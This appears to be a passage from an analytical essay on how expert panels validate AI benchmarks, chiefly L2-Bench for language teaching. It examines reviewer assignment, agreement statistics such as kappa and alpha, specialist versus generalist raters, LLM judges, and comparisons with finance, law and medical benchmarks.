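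Cui and colleagues instead add a reward for each different group among a paper's reviewers, where the groups can be regions or areas of expertise. On one dataset, this raised their measure of diversity from 0.835 to 0.949 and reduced the total fit by only 0.6%. The loss should be larger for a benchmark, because the researchers had assigned reviewers to regions at random, so a reviewer from another region was just as likely to be an expert. Among language teachers, background and expertise go together, and a rater brought in from another group to judge a mark scheme will usually know less about mark schemes.

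Rewarding a type of assignment also doesn't guarantee it. When Cui and colleagues rewarded assignments that included a senior reviewer, 81.5% of papers got one. When they assigned senior reviewers first and everyone else afterwards, all papers got one, and the total fit barely changed. A benchmark team could also assign specialists first, but this can leave too few people to serve as outsiders. In the six-rater example, Ana and Dan could fill all eight specialist places for lesson planning and feedback, leaving nobody to give A1 and A2 an outside rating. Solving for the specialist and outsider places together avoids this.

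The team should still randomise part of the assignment. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used data from a workshop and from AAAI 2022, where organisers had randomised part of the matching. This reduced review quality only marginally and let the researchers estimate how other matching methods would have performed. Random allocation among eligible raters was therefore the right choice for L2-Bench, but the draw should have included only items that still needed a rating.

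## What do agreement and disagreement among experts show?

If three practitioners rate a mark scheme 5, 5 and 2, the scheme may have a fault that two of them missed, the third rater may be strict, or competent people may differ about such schemes. We can't tell which from the ratings of a single item. Statistics calculated over many items can help, but they measure different things, and a panel can score well on one and badly on another.

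### Five measures of agreement

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | How far do two raters agree beyond chance? |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same, with Po averaged over all pairs of raters on each item | How far do several raters agree beyond chance? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do / De | How much less do raters disagree than they would by chance, even if some ratings are missing? |
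| Cronbach's alpha | k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of raters' totals) | Do raters who score one item high also score the others high? |
| Intraclass correlation | V(item) / (V(item) + V(rater) + V(error)) | What share of the variation comes from the items? |

Cohen's kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the share of verdicts on which raters agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark the same 100 criteria. They both pass 88, both fail 4 and disagree on 8, split evenly, so their raw agreement, Po, is 92%. Each of them passes 92 criteria, so if they had assigned their verdicts at random, they would have agreed on 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 85.3%, which is Pe. Kappa is therefore (92 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3), or about 0.46.

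Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings on every item, but not necessarily from the same people. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, used it to check a benchmark in which a model interviews a simulated client with a legal problem. Annotators read extracts and classified the client's manner as cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Fleiss' kappa was 0.917. If the four manners were equally common, this means pairs of annotators agreed about 94% of the time on average (own calculation).

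Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than one between 4 and 5. The L2-Bench plan specified Fleiss' kappa with five ratings per item, but only 60% of items received at least three, so Edgell and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha instead.

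Cronbach's alpha comes from questionnaires, where k is the number of questions and the respondents are the people being measured. The intraclass correlation has several versions. In the one above, a high value is good because it means that ratings depend mostly on what the raters are rating.

### High raw agreement, low alpha

Practitioners in Stage C of L2-Bench marked answers pass or fail on each criterion. They agreed 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.362.

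Raters can agree 89.8% of the time and still have an alpha of only 0.362 if most verdicts were passes. That alpha means that their 10.2% disagreement was 63.8% of the disagreement expected by chance, which must then have been about 16%. For pass or fail verdicts, expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of passes, so p was about 91%. Raters giving passes at random at that rate would have agreed 84% of the time. The practitioners agreed about 6 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 16 (own calculations).

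The same raw agreement would look very different on a more even set of verdicts (own calculations):

| Share of verdicts that are passes | Agreement expected by chance | Alpha if raw agreement is 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.68 |
| 91% | 84% | 0.36 |

Alpha is arguably too harsh here. If nearly every answer meets nearly every criterion, raters have few chances to show that they can recognise a failure, and a few slips will lower alpha sharply. A more direct test is how often a second practitioner agreed with the first. When one practitioner passed a criterion, a second also passed it about 94% of the time, but when one failed it, a second also failed it only about 42% of the time (own calculations). The practitioners therefore agreed much less about failures, which the benchmark relies on to distinguish between models.

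Edgell and colleagues take a more favorable view, writing that 89.8% agreement among 221 practitioners from 45 countries indicates "construct clarity", meaning that practitioners largely share an idea of competent work. But only 145 of the 221 gave verdicts on criteria, and the argument doesn't account for the 84% agreement expected by chance.

Another published figure does not fit well with the 91%. Practitioners passed the reference answers on only 80.9% of criteria, although the team had designed those answers to earn full marks. If about half of the answers in Stage C were reference answers, the overall pass rate could hardly exceed 90%, even if the model's answers had passed every criterion (own calculation). The 80.9% may come from a smaller set of items, but it is still low for answers that serve as the standard.

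### The student pilot

The earlier pilot had produced even less agreement. The students, from master's programmes at the University of Birmingham, worked in eight teams for two to three hours a week over six weeks. Their training included practice items and discussions meant to align their standards.

Edgell and colleagues collected 1,128 of a possible 2,632 ratings on 325 items. The maximum is about eight ratings per item, or one per team (own calculation). The teams' response rates ranged from 15% to 89%. Every item got at least one rating and 77% got three or more, which is better coverage than the practitioner study achieved.

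The students gave the tasks an average of 4.24 out of 5 for authenticity and the criteria 3.93. Krippendorff's alpha for the criteria was −0.01, so the students agreed no more than chance would predict. Alpha was negative for eight of the twelve competencies, and the highest value was 0.10, for course planning. Ratings clustered around 4 and 5, which lowers alpha as a high pass rate does, but alpha was so close to zero that, even allowing for this, the students agreed little beyond chance.

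Yet Cronbach's alpha for the same ratings was 0.95, which is normally considered excellent. Edgell and colleagues concluded that the items measured a coherent concept but that the students applied different standards to it. They called this a promising early sign that the benchmark's idea of good teaching was sound.

The conclusion doesn't follow. In a questionnaire about anxiety, a high Cronbach's alpha means that people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, so the questions probably reflect something about those people. Here the respondents are the raters, so a high alpha describes the raters. It means that those who were generous about one item tended to be generous about the rest.

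As an extreme case, suppose Ana rates three items 5, 5 and 5, and Ben rates them 2, 2 and 2. Neither distinguishes between the items. Cronbach's alpha is still 1, because Ana is consistently more generous than Ben, while Krippendorff's alpha, with squared distances as in the pilot, is −0.67 (own calculations). One would expect high consistency and poor agreement from raters who differ in severity, whatever the quality of the items.

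The large number of items also inflates Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k items whose ratings have an average pairwise correlation of r. The team kept only the roughly 250 items with at least three ratings. With that many items, an average correlation of 0.07 is enough for an alpha of 0.95. The same correlation gives an alpha of about 0.6 for the 20 or so items in a single competency (own calculations), which is in line with the low-to-moderate values the team found for most competencies.

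Finally, about half of the ratings in the calculation were missing, and Edgell and colleagues replaced them with averages. They acknowledge that this may have raised alpha, but argue that it doesn't matter because 0.95 is so high. That reasoning is circular, because the replacements may be part of why alpha is so high.

### Do practitioners share a sense of quality?

Edgell and colleagues blamed the pilot's poor agreement mainly on the raters being students with their own implicit standards, and expected practitioners' ratings to be more informative. In March 2026, practitioners gave the tasks an average of 4.42 for authenticity and the criteria an average of 4.18. These averages exceeded their respective targets of 4.0 and 3.5, both overall and in each of the twelve competencies.

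Krippendorff's alpha still did not show strong agreement on individual items. The team attributes this partly to having only about three ratings per item, but having so few ratings makes alpha less precise without systematically lowering it.

Cronbach's alpha was 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for criteria, which the main text calls moderate. The scale in the paper's own appendix rates 0.53 as "poor" and 0.61 as "questionable", and the planned target was above 0.70. For the reasons above, it is unclear why a higher figure would be better, since it would mainly mean that raters differed more consistently in severity.

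The team also measured severity directly, by splitting the variation in ratings into two parts.

| Rating | Variance between raters | Remaining variance | Raters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.158 | 0.436 | 27% |
| Criteria | 0.163 | 0.340 | 33% |

The last column, which the paper calls an intraclass correlation, is the share due to raters rather than items, so a high value is undesirable if ratings are meant to reflect the items. The two sets of results may be the same finding in different forms. Shares of 27% and 33% would by themselves produce Cronbach's alphas of about 0.52 and 0.59 over three items (own calculation), very close to the 0.53 and 0.61 that the team found. The match could be a coincidence, because the team had to fit the statistic to very patchy data.

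Edgell and colleagues describe the remaining 67–73% of the variance as item quality plus error. They take it as evidence that practitioners "track a shared underlying quality signal" while using the scale differently. But their model is:

rating = overall average + rater's severity + remainder

It has no term for the item, so it cannot tell whether two practitioners who rated the same item had anything in common. If every practitioner had given random scores around a personal average, the model could have produced exactly the same table. The authenticity figures fit any of the following divisions (own calculations):

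| Variance from items | Variance from error | Items' share of all variance | Reliability of an average of three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.436 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.336 | 17% | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.136 | 51% | 0.75 |

In the first row, practitioners share no sense of which items are better, and in the last they share a strong one. The team could find out which row is closest to the truth by adding an item term to the model. The methods paper describes a plan for a model with an item term, to compare competencies.

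The results paper also states that L2-Bench raters agreed strongly about the relative ranking of items, even where their absolute ratings differed. This claim is hard to establish from these data. Comparing two people's rankings requires at least two items that both have rated, and the average pair of practitioners had fewer than one item in ten in common (own calculation). A model with an item term could pool evidence from many such pairs, but the model the team fitted could not.

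The items may still be good. If all 474 were excellent, practitioners would have almost no differences in quality to agree about, and the items' share of the variance would be close to zero. The averages are therefore decent evidence that practitioners find the benchmark as a whole realistic, but much weaker evidence about which items are better than others. Edgell and colleagues conclude that results for whole competencies are more informative than results for single items, which seems right.

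### Disagreement as information

Edgell and colleagues defend their low agreement by citing *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers label educational data. It argues that researchers should use agreement statistics to find and understand disagreement, not as a pass mark. For example, one expert may see a tutor's hint as good support for a struggling student, while another, with an equally defensible view of teaching, sees it as giving away the answer. Calling one of them wrong would hide a real disagreement about good teaching.

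High agreement can also mislead. If researchers define engagement as raising a hand, observers will agree almost perfectly but will all miss the quiet student who is thinking hard. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) argues on similar grounds that consensus alone is not enough to validate labels for complex, subjective data.

Thomas and colleagues are especially critical of papers whose researchers say they discussed disagreements until kappa reached 0.80. Unless those researchers explain how they settled each case, a reader can't tell whether they clarified a definition or deferred to the more confident person.

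This argument is partly persuasive, but it doesn't fit L2-Bench well. Thomas and colleagues themselves warn that persistently low agreement is a clear risk where people need stable estimates that hold across raters and contexts. A benchmark that ranks models to within a percentage point or two needs such estimates. Thomas and colleagues contrast this need with collecting examples for teacher training, where it may be enough to keep the few cases on which experts agree.

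Treating disagreement as information also takes work. Thomas and colleagues want researchers to locate the disagreement, report who the raters were, and use what they learn to improve definitions. An alpha of 0.362 doesn't show which criteria practitioners disputed or why, and without those details researchers can't justify calling the disagreement informative.

A reasonable test of expert disagreement is whether it is predictable. If a second panel would split over the same items, or if raters who mark a criterion as failed give similar reasons, the dispute is about the item. If the disputed items change from panel to panel, the first panel's disagreement was mostly noise. L2-Bench collected optional comments that could help explain raters' reasons, but it had only about three ratings per item, too few to test whether splits recur. A team could test this by sending 50 disputed and 50 undisputed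 items to three new raters each, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per rating (own calculation).

### Agreement in law and finance

Experts in other fields often agree more, though they usually answer different kinds of questions. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 230 real requests for financial information and analysis. To check the automatic scoring, two of three senior financial experts independently judged each sample. They decided whether an agent's records supported a claim, whether the claim was true, whether an answer met a rubric item, and which of two answers was better. The table compares their agreement with that of the L2-Bench practitioners.

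| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha | Agreement expected by chance (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: do the agent's records support the claim? | 93.1% | 0.86 | 51% |
| Finance: is the claim true? | 90.3% | 0.81 | 49% |
| Finance: does the answer meet a desirable criterion? | 86.4% | 0.73 | 50% |
| Finance: does the answer show a listed fault? | 85.4% | 0.71 | 50% |
| Finance: which answer is better? | 71% | Not given | 33–50% |
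| L2-Bench: does the answer meet the criterion? | 89.8% | 0.36 | 84% |

The financial experts agreed less often on rubric items than the language teachers did, but their agreement beyond chance was about twice as high because their verdicts were more evenly split. For preferences, the experts could also declare a tie. Their 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, depending on how often they declared ties (own calculation).

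In law, Zhang and colleagues compared experts with a panel of LLM judges on 422 rubric items. Each item covered whether a model had asked the client a necessary question or dealt with a necessary legal issue. The experts and the LLM judges agreed on 95.5% of the items, with a kappa of 0.848. This suggests that the items left little room for interpretation, though it doesn't show how closely two lawyers would agree.

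These comparisons favor the smaller panels. Three senior experts working on one project probably have similar training and had time to learn the same instructions, whereas the L2-Bench verdicts came from 145 people in varied jobs and many countries. A kappa of 0.86 among people so different would have been much stronger evidence that the criteria were clear.

### Narrower questions

In *AgenticFinBench*, the same small group of experts made all the judgements, and they agreed less as the questions grew broader. Checking whether a figure appears in a record requires little interpretation, while choosing the better of two analyses means weighing accuracy, reasoning and usefulness together.

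L2-Bench criteria vary in the same way. "Creates a complete 45-minute lesson plan" is fairly easy to check. To judge "Activities engage students", a rater has to imagine a class, and two teachers may imagine very different ones. This second criterion is worth 8 of the 68 points on that item, so a dispute about it moves the answer's score by 12 percentage points (own calculation), while the two best models on the leaderboard are 1.4 points apart. Averaging over 1,000 items will cancel out random disputes of this kind, but not a systematic tendency to rate one style of answer generously on engagement.

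Unclear wording causes some of the disagreement, and a test of the LLM judges gives an idea of how much. Edgell and colleagues had several language models score the same answers three times and examined 101 cases in which a model changed its verdict.

| Cause of the changed verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer was close to the threshold | 41 |
| The criterion could mean more than one thing | 21 |
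| The model confused a fault with a merit | 11 |
| It was unclear whether the answer had to state something outright | 10 |
| It was unclear which parts of the answer counted | 9 |
| It was unclear who the answer was for | 9 |

Borderline answers will always be a problem when raters can only choose pass or fail. But 49 of the 101 cases came from a criterion or task that left something unspecified, which better wording might fix. People may not have trouble with the same things as language models, though practitioners' comments also mentioned borderline cases.

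Narrower questions can leave out what matters. Raters would agree far more on "Does at least one activity require students to talk to each other?" than on "Activities engage students", but a dull lesson could meet the narrower criterion. Thomas and colleagues note that broad judgements of teaching quality often predict learning better than counts of specific behaviours do, even though observers agree less on the broad judgements. A team could keep the broad criterion and add two or three narrow ones. If raters agree on the narrow ones but split on the broad one, they disagree about teaching, not about what the lesson plan contains.

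### What calibration adds

Calibration means training raters to apply a standard in the same way before their ratings count. In the pilot, students still did not agree after five hours of calibration, and the practitioners had much less training than that.

Edgell and colleagues write that their procedure mirrors the rigour of established systems for observing classrooms, such as BROMP, a method for recording students' behaviour and emotions. The comparison is generous, because L2-Bench raters took no test like the one BROMP requires. According to Thomas and colleagues, a BROMP trainee must reach a kappa of about 0.6 with a certified trainer before collecting any data.

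A similar test could be given to the raters who check an LLM judge. L2-Bench items have about 18 criteria each, so three practice items would produce about 54 verdicts to compare with an agreed key, in about half an hour. The practice answers would need deliberate faults, because if 91% of criteria were met, as in the real study, there would be only about five failures to find, and a rater who passed everything would look competent. If about half of the criteria were failed, the standard error of a rater's kappa would be around 0.08 (own calculations), which is precise enough to identify people who have misunderstood the task. Half an hour is reasonable to ask of volunteers who have offered three and a half hours or more.

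If the benchmark's authors write the key, however, calibration can teach raters to reproduce the authors' opinions, which would raise agreement but make the panel less independent. The safest approach is probably to train raters on what a question means, such as whether a criterion about timing covers homework, and let them judge the quality of a lesson themselves.

### What to do with disputed items

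Under the L2-Bench plan, any one statistical signal would be enough to flag an item for review. Experts on the development team would then decide whether to keep, revise or exclude the item, and record why.

| Signal | Threshold | What it takes with three raters (own calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | Average below 2.5 for authenticity or criteria | Ratings that add up to 7 or less |
| Disagreement | Standard deviation above 2.0 | One rating of 1, one of 5, and a third that is not 3 |
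| Preference for AI | All raters prefer the model's answer to the reference answer | Happens to about one item in eight by chance |
| Comments | At least two raters describe a systematic problem | Two of the three must write an optional comment |

The threshold for disagreement is so high that it hardly works. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the widest spread possible for three different ratings, but they would not trigger a flag because their standard deviation is exactly 2.0. Ratings of 2 and 5 from two people would, because their standard deviation is 2.1. These figures use the usual formula for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of ratings. If the team's software divided by the number of ratings instead, the standard deviation on a five-point scale could never exceed 2.0, and nothing would be flagged.

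In practice, an item would be flagged only if a rater gave it a 1, which must have been rare given the average of 4.42. Suppose that 1% of authenticity ratings were 1s, 2% were 2s, 8% were 3s, 33% were 4s and 56% were 5s, which roughly reproduces the published average and spread. About 2% of items with three ratings would then be flagged for disagreement even if all the items were equally good (own calculation). Most of these flags would come from one harsh rater, who might have noticed a fault that the others missed or might have misread the task.

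The preference signal has the opposite problem and can raise many false alarms. Practitioners in the March study chose the reference answer in 51.3% of comparisons. If they had been choosing almost at random, about 90 of the 504 items would still have had unanimous votes for the model's answer, mostly items with only one or two votes (own calculation). Experts can dismiss these items, but reviewing them takes time away from better leads.

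A better rule for disagreement would compare each rating with that rater's average. A 2 from someone who averages 4.8 is stronger evidence of a problem with an item than a 2 from someone who averages 3. The team could then rank the items by how far their ratings fell below the raters' averages and review as many as it had time for, without a fixed threshold.

It is unclear whether the team excluded any items because of the flags. According to the results paper, one version of the leaderboard uses only items that practitioners had reviewed and confirmed. But that version covers all 504 sampled items, including the 30 that nobody rated, so the team evidently did not remove disputed items from it. The nine models ranked in the same order on these items as on the full set.

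*AgenticFinBench* used ratings efficiently by bringing in the third expert only when the first two disagreed. Suppose each expert gets 90% of yes/no verdicts right and their errors are independent. The first two will disagree 18% of the time, so each verdict will need 2.18 ratings on average, and 97% of the final labels will be right. A majority vote of three experts on every verdict would be equally accurate but would need three ratings each (own calculations).

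Having a third expert settle disagreements is efficient only if there is a right answer. The first two experts disagreed on 29% of preferences between answers, and the third expert's taste decided those cases. The published labels for those cases then look as firm as the ones on which everyone agreed. A team that adjudicates should therefore measure agreement before the third expert steps in, as *AgenticFinBench* does, and keep the original verdicts.

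Zhang and colleagues had a second legal expert review each completed legal case and rubric for completeness and accuracy. A reviewer who sees finished work can correct it at once, but may also accept things she would not have written herself. This kind of review also produces no independent judgements from which to calculate agreement.

A team can keep disputed items and report the disagreement, rather than delete them as *BizCompass* did. Thomas and colleagues suggest letting labels record more than one interpretation, along with the rater's confidence. For a rubric, a team could report scores with and without the disputed criteria. The dispute matters for ranking models only if the two sets of scores produce different rankings, and readers should be told when they do.

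**Language models as validators.** A team short of experts might use language models to settle disputes or look for faulty items. Thomas and colleagues call using one AI system to check another circular validation, since the two may share blind spots. They also cite evidence that seeing a model's labels first can make people less accurate when the model is wrong, so the panel should rate each item before seeing any model output about it.

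Agreement between models is easy to obtain. On 326 criteria, the L2-Bench judge and a judge from another company, DeepSeek, gave the same verdict 92.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.764. But both applied criteria that somebody else had written, so their agreement does not show whether those criteria were worth including.

The L2-Bench judge also agreed with the human raters' majority vote more closely than the raters agreed with one another. Its kappa against the majority is 0.72 in the appendix but 0.75 in the main text, which is the DeepSeek judge's figure in the appendix. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so almost any competent rater will agree with it more than with a single colleague. The judge's higher agreement therefore does not make it a better rater than a practitioner, and Edgell and colleagues caution that the two kinds of agreement are not directly comparable.

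A fairer comparison is to leave out one practitioner at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. Thomas and colleagues describe a test like this, which needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. A model that passes could take over some routine scoring. Before using the model to find faulty items, a team would have to run the test on a sample with known faults, which practitioners would first need to identify.

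## Do specialists judge differently from other practitioners?

Grouping practitioners by competency is useful only if the groups would judge the same items differently. If they do, the choice of group can determine the result. For example, L2-Bench's target for its criteria is 3.5. If teachers rated a set of mark schemes 4.0 and test developers rated it 3.2, it would pass with the teachers and fail with the test developers.

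Two groups can also have the same average and disagree about almost every item. Suppose Ana, a teacher, and Ben, a test developer, rate four mark schemes:

| Rater | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 | Scheme 3 | Scheme 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |

Ana would send back scheme 2, and Ben would send back scheme 1. Their averages are the same, but a panel with only one of them would miss a possible fault. To find out whether groups judge differently, researchers therefore need to compare the groups' verdicts on the same items.

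### The L2-Bench comparisons

One aim of the March 2026 study by Edgell and colleagues was to test whether ratings differed between practitioner groups. They conclude that practitioners from diverse professional backgrounds rated the items similarly, with no effect above r = 0.10. But they compared practitioners by recruitment channel, years of experience and region, and report no comparison of the six expertise groups they had designed the panel around, although the intake survey had recorded people's roles and expertise.

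The comparisons they did make are poor substitutes. The publisher's staff may include test developers, editors and former teachers, so comparing staff with outsiders is a weak test of whether expertise matters. Experience hardly varied, since 189 of the 221 raters had more than ten years in education, 18 had six to ten, and only 8 had two to five (the breakdown leaves out the other six). Because the smallest group has so few people, the difference between its average and the largest group's has a margin of error of about ±0.34 points (own calculation), so the comparison could easily miss a gap of a quarter of a point.

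The comparisons also pooled all twelve competencies. If test developers rated items on creating assessments half a point lower than teachers did, and rated everything else the same, the pooled averages would differ by only 0.04 points (own calculation), because assessment items are a twelfth of the sample. A half-point difference on those items would justify a separate group for assessment, but the pooled comparison would almost certainly miss it.

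The published test result also doesn't match the paper's methods section, which describes comparing each rater's average. The team used the Mann-Whitney test, which takes every possible pair of one value from each group and counts how often the first group's value is higher. This count, called U, could not have exceeded 2,555, the number of possible pairs between 73 outside practitioners and 35 staff. The published U is 108,961, so the team must have compared single ratings instead, probably 900 or more of them from 108 people (own calculation).

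The test assumes that ratings are independent, but several ratings from one strict person are not. About 27% of the variance in authenticity ratings came from differences between raters, who gave 6.5 ratings each on average, so the variance of a group's average is about 2.5 times what it would be with independent ratings. Outside practitioners rated authenticity higher than staff did (p = 0.003) and higher than the teacher panel did (p = 0.001). Correcting for the dependence between ratings raises these p-values to roughly 0.06 and 0.04 (own calculations), which is weak evidence of a difference given how many comparisons the team made. The correction leaves the differences between the groups' averages unchanged, but it shows that the study's 1,447 ratings provide less information about those differences than the same number of independent ratings would.

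The limit of r = 0.10 is less reassuring than it sounds, too. The paper defines r as the rank-biserial correlation:

r = 2U / (n₁ × n₂) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The result is 0 if neither group tends to rate higher and 1 if every rating in the first group is higher than every rating in the second. But the published values don't fit this formula. The 30 ratings from Japan reportedly differed from the rest with r = 0.09 and p < 0.001. With so few ratings, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.09 would have a p-value of about 0.35. All three published values of r instead fit the test's z-score divided by the square root of the total number of ratings, 1,447 (own calculations).

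That measure is small whenever one of the groups is small. Even if every rating from Japan had been lower than every rating from elsewhere, the measure would have stayed below 0.3. The formula in the paper would give a difference of about 0.3 for Japan instead of 0.09 (own calculations). Practitioners in Japan rated the tasks' authenticity 3.71 on average, compared with 4.42 overall.

Edgell and colleagues attribute Japan's result to sampling variation, which is possible because the ratings came from only six people. If those six were typical of the whole panel, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. But Japan was one of 45 countries, and the chance that at least one of them would look this unusual is about one or two in a hundred (own calculations). There may well be a real difference, perhaps because the requests that teachers make depend on how schools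 in their country work.

The team could still compare assessment specialists with everyone else on the items for creating assessments, which should have about 109 ratings. Even if half of these came from specialists, a gap between the groups of less than about a third of a point would be hard to distinguish from chance (own calculations).

### Two groups of physicians

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, includes a much larger comparison. It contains 2,500 clinical cases in Chinese, each with 30 pass or fail criteria. To measure agreement between experts, two separate groups of physicians marked the answers of 11 models to 250 of the cases. Each group gave 82,500 verdicts on the same answers and criteria.

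The groups differed in seniority. The project had two teams of scoring physicians. One had 90 people, including 80 residents (doctors still training in a specialty), and the other had 45, all attending physicians or more senior. The first expert group had 84 annotators and the second had 45, so they presumably came from these two teams.

The first group passed 51.0% of the criteria and the second 54.3%. Judging by these averages, the groups were nearly interchangeable, and the senior physicians were, if anything, slightly more lenient. Comparing individual verdicts gives a different picture. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement by Macro-F1, which is calculated separately for passes and failures and then averaged:

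F1 for passes = 2 × criteria both groups passed / (passes by group 1 + passes by group 2)

Agreement between the groups averaged 0.772 across the 11 models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Together with the pass rates, this means that the groups disagreed on about 23% of verdicts. Only the second group gave a pass on about 13% of the criteria, and only the first group did on about 10%, so the disagreements largely cancelled out in the average pass rates. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.55 (own calculations).

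Two groups could disagree on almost a quarter of all verdicts and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Each model received 7,500 verdicts from each group. If those disagreements were random, they would change the difference between the groups' pass rates for a model by only about half a percentage point (own calculation), while the models' scores on the full benchmark range from 39.6% to 52.1%. Matching rankings are good news for anyone choosing a model. But a validation panel is meant to find faults in the benchmark's items, and matching rankings are very weak evidence that the groups would find the same ones.

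Systematic disagreements are more serious because they can favour one model over another. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had almost fainted. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview, but left points such as emergency thresholds implicit or general. Macro-F1 for this answer was only 0.253, so the groups disagreed on about 20 or more of the 30 criteria (own calculation). Macro-F1 was 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. The physicians evidently differed on whether general advice can satisfy a specific criterion, and a model that tends to give general advice would do better with the more accepting group.

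Zheng and colleagues mainly explain the differences in agreement between models this way, but the number of annotators is another possible cause. For four models, more than 20 people from the second group marked the answers, and these models had the highest agreement, from 0.791 to 0.837. For the other seven, between 4 and 12 people from that group marked the answers, and agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.783. When only a few people mark a model's answers, one or two with unusual standards can lower agreement considerably, whatever the answers are like.

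The choice of group also affected how good the LLM judges looked. The team compared three judges with each group, using Macro-F1:

| Judge | Agreement with group 1 | Agreement with group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before extra training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

A team that required at least 0.75 would accept GPT-5.1 on the first group's evidence and reject it on the second's. But the judges rank in the same order in both columns, so the group matters more for deciding whether a judge is good enough than for choosing between judges. Part of the gap for GPT-5.1 is probably because it is a strict judge. It passed only 36.9% of the criteria, which is further from the second group's pass rate than from the first's.

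### Disagreement within a group

None of this proves that residents and senior physicians judge differently. Two residents would also disagree on many criteria, and Zheng and colleagues report no agreement figures within either group. The effect of grouping is the extra disagreement between groups:

effect of grouping = average agreement within groups − agreement between groups

If pairs of residents and pairs of senior physicians each agree on 78% of verdicts, then 77% agreement in mixed pairs would mean that seniority hardly matters, while only 65% would mean that it matters a lot.

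Other medical studies indicate roughly how much disagreement to expect within one panel. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether the same answers were correct. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.612 over all 45 pairs of physicians, slightly higher than the roughly 0.55 between the two groups in *ClinConsensus*. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) compared individual physicians with their colleagues on 411 cancer criteria. Macro-F1 averaged 0.625, well below the 0.772 between the groups in *ClinConsensus*.

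These studies used different questions and answers, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the two groups of physicians disagreed more than colleagues in the same group would have. The disagreement in *ClinConsensus* may mostly reflect differences between individual physicians. If so, adding raters would help more than changing the mix.

The baseline has to come from the same kind of rater making the same judgment. The ten physicians in the German study agreed far less on how difficult a question was than on whether answers were correct (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208, compared with an average of 0.598). Rating the authenticity of a teaching task is arguably closer to rating difficulty than to checking an answer. Two groups of teachers could therefore disagree a good deal about authenticity even if there is no systematic difference between the groups.

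### Judging outside one's specialty

A senior cardiologist may be no better than a resident at judging a skin complaint, because seniority doesn't bring expertise in every specialty. In a small example from *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of two simulated patients in each of 41 scenarios. The gastroenterologist among them called the patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of which had nothing to do with gastroenterology. Agreement was much higher on the other 19. The paper attributes the disagreement to the gastroenterologist's limited confidence outside the specialty rather than to a real conflict about realism.

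That explanation is plausible, but higher agreement on the 19 scenarios is poor evidence for it. Suppose the other two physicians always preferred the same patient, and the gastroenterologist agreed with them in all but the 22 scenarios where the gastroenterologist was undecided. Agreement with each colleague would then be 19 of 41 scenarios, or 46%. Excluding the 22 undecided scenarios would raise it to 100% (own calculation), whatever the reason for the indecision.

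Most of the undecided scenarios were outside the gastroenterologist's specialty, but it is also unclear how much this shows. If 30 of the 41 scenarios were outside the specialty, about 16 of the 22 undecided ones would be too, even if the gastroenterologist had been undecided at random (own calculation). It would be more useful to compare the share of scenarios left undecided inside the specialty with the share outside it. A benchmark team could easily make this comparison by adding "I can't judge this" to its rating scale and counting how often each group chooses it for each competency.

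*Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020) suggests that a job title can be a poor guide to how someone judges. In the study, 14 ophthalmologists and optometrists rated 13 methods of explaining a computer's diagnoses on 60 eye images. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings was mostly around 0.5. The clearest outlier was an optometrist with relatively little experience of the type of scan used, whose ratings correlated less with everyone else's, including those of the other optometrists.

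The strongest correlation, 0.76, was between two clinicians. The paper calls both of them optometrists in one place but earlier lists one as an ophthalmologist. If the earlier list is right, the two clinicians who agreed most closely belonged to different professions. One outlier can't establish much, but the result fits the case for asking people about specific work they have done instead of grouping them by occupation.

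### An experiment with planted errors

Agreement rates between groups can't show which group is right. If teachers and test developers disagree about a mark scheme, the test developers may have found a fault, or they may be applying a rule that doesn't matter in a classroom. A team can settle this for one competency by planting known faults in some items and comparing how often each group finds them.

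For creating assessments, the experiment could start with 24 sound items. Experts who are not on the panel would prepare three versions of each:

- an unchanged version
- a version with a technical fault, such as a multiple-choice question with two defensible answers
- a version with a practical fault, such as a speaking test that a teacher with thirty pupils could never fit into the timetable

The practical faults matter because an experiment with only technical faults would favour test developers. A second expert should confirm that each fault is real and that the unchanged versions have no serious faults.

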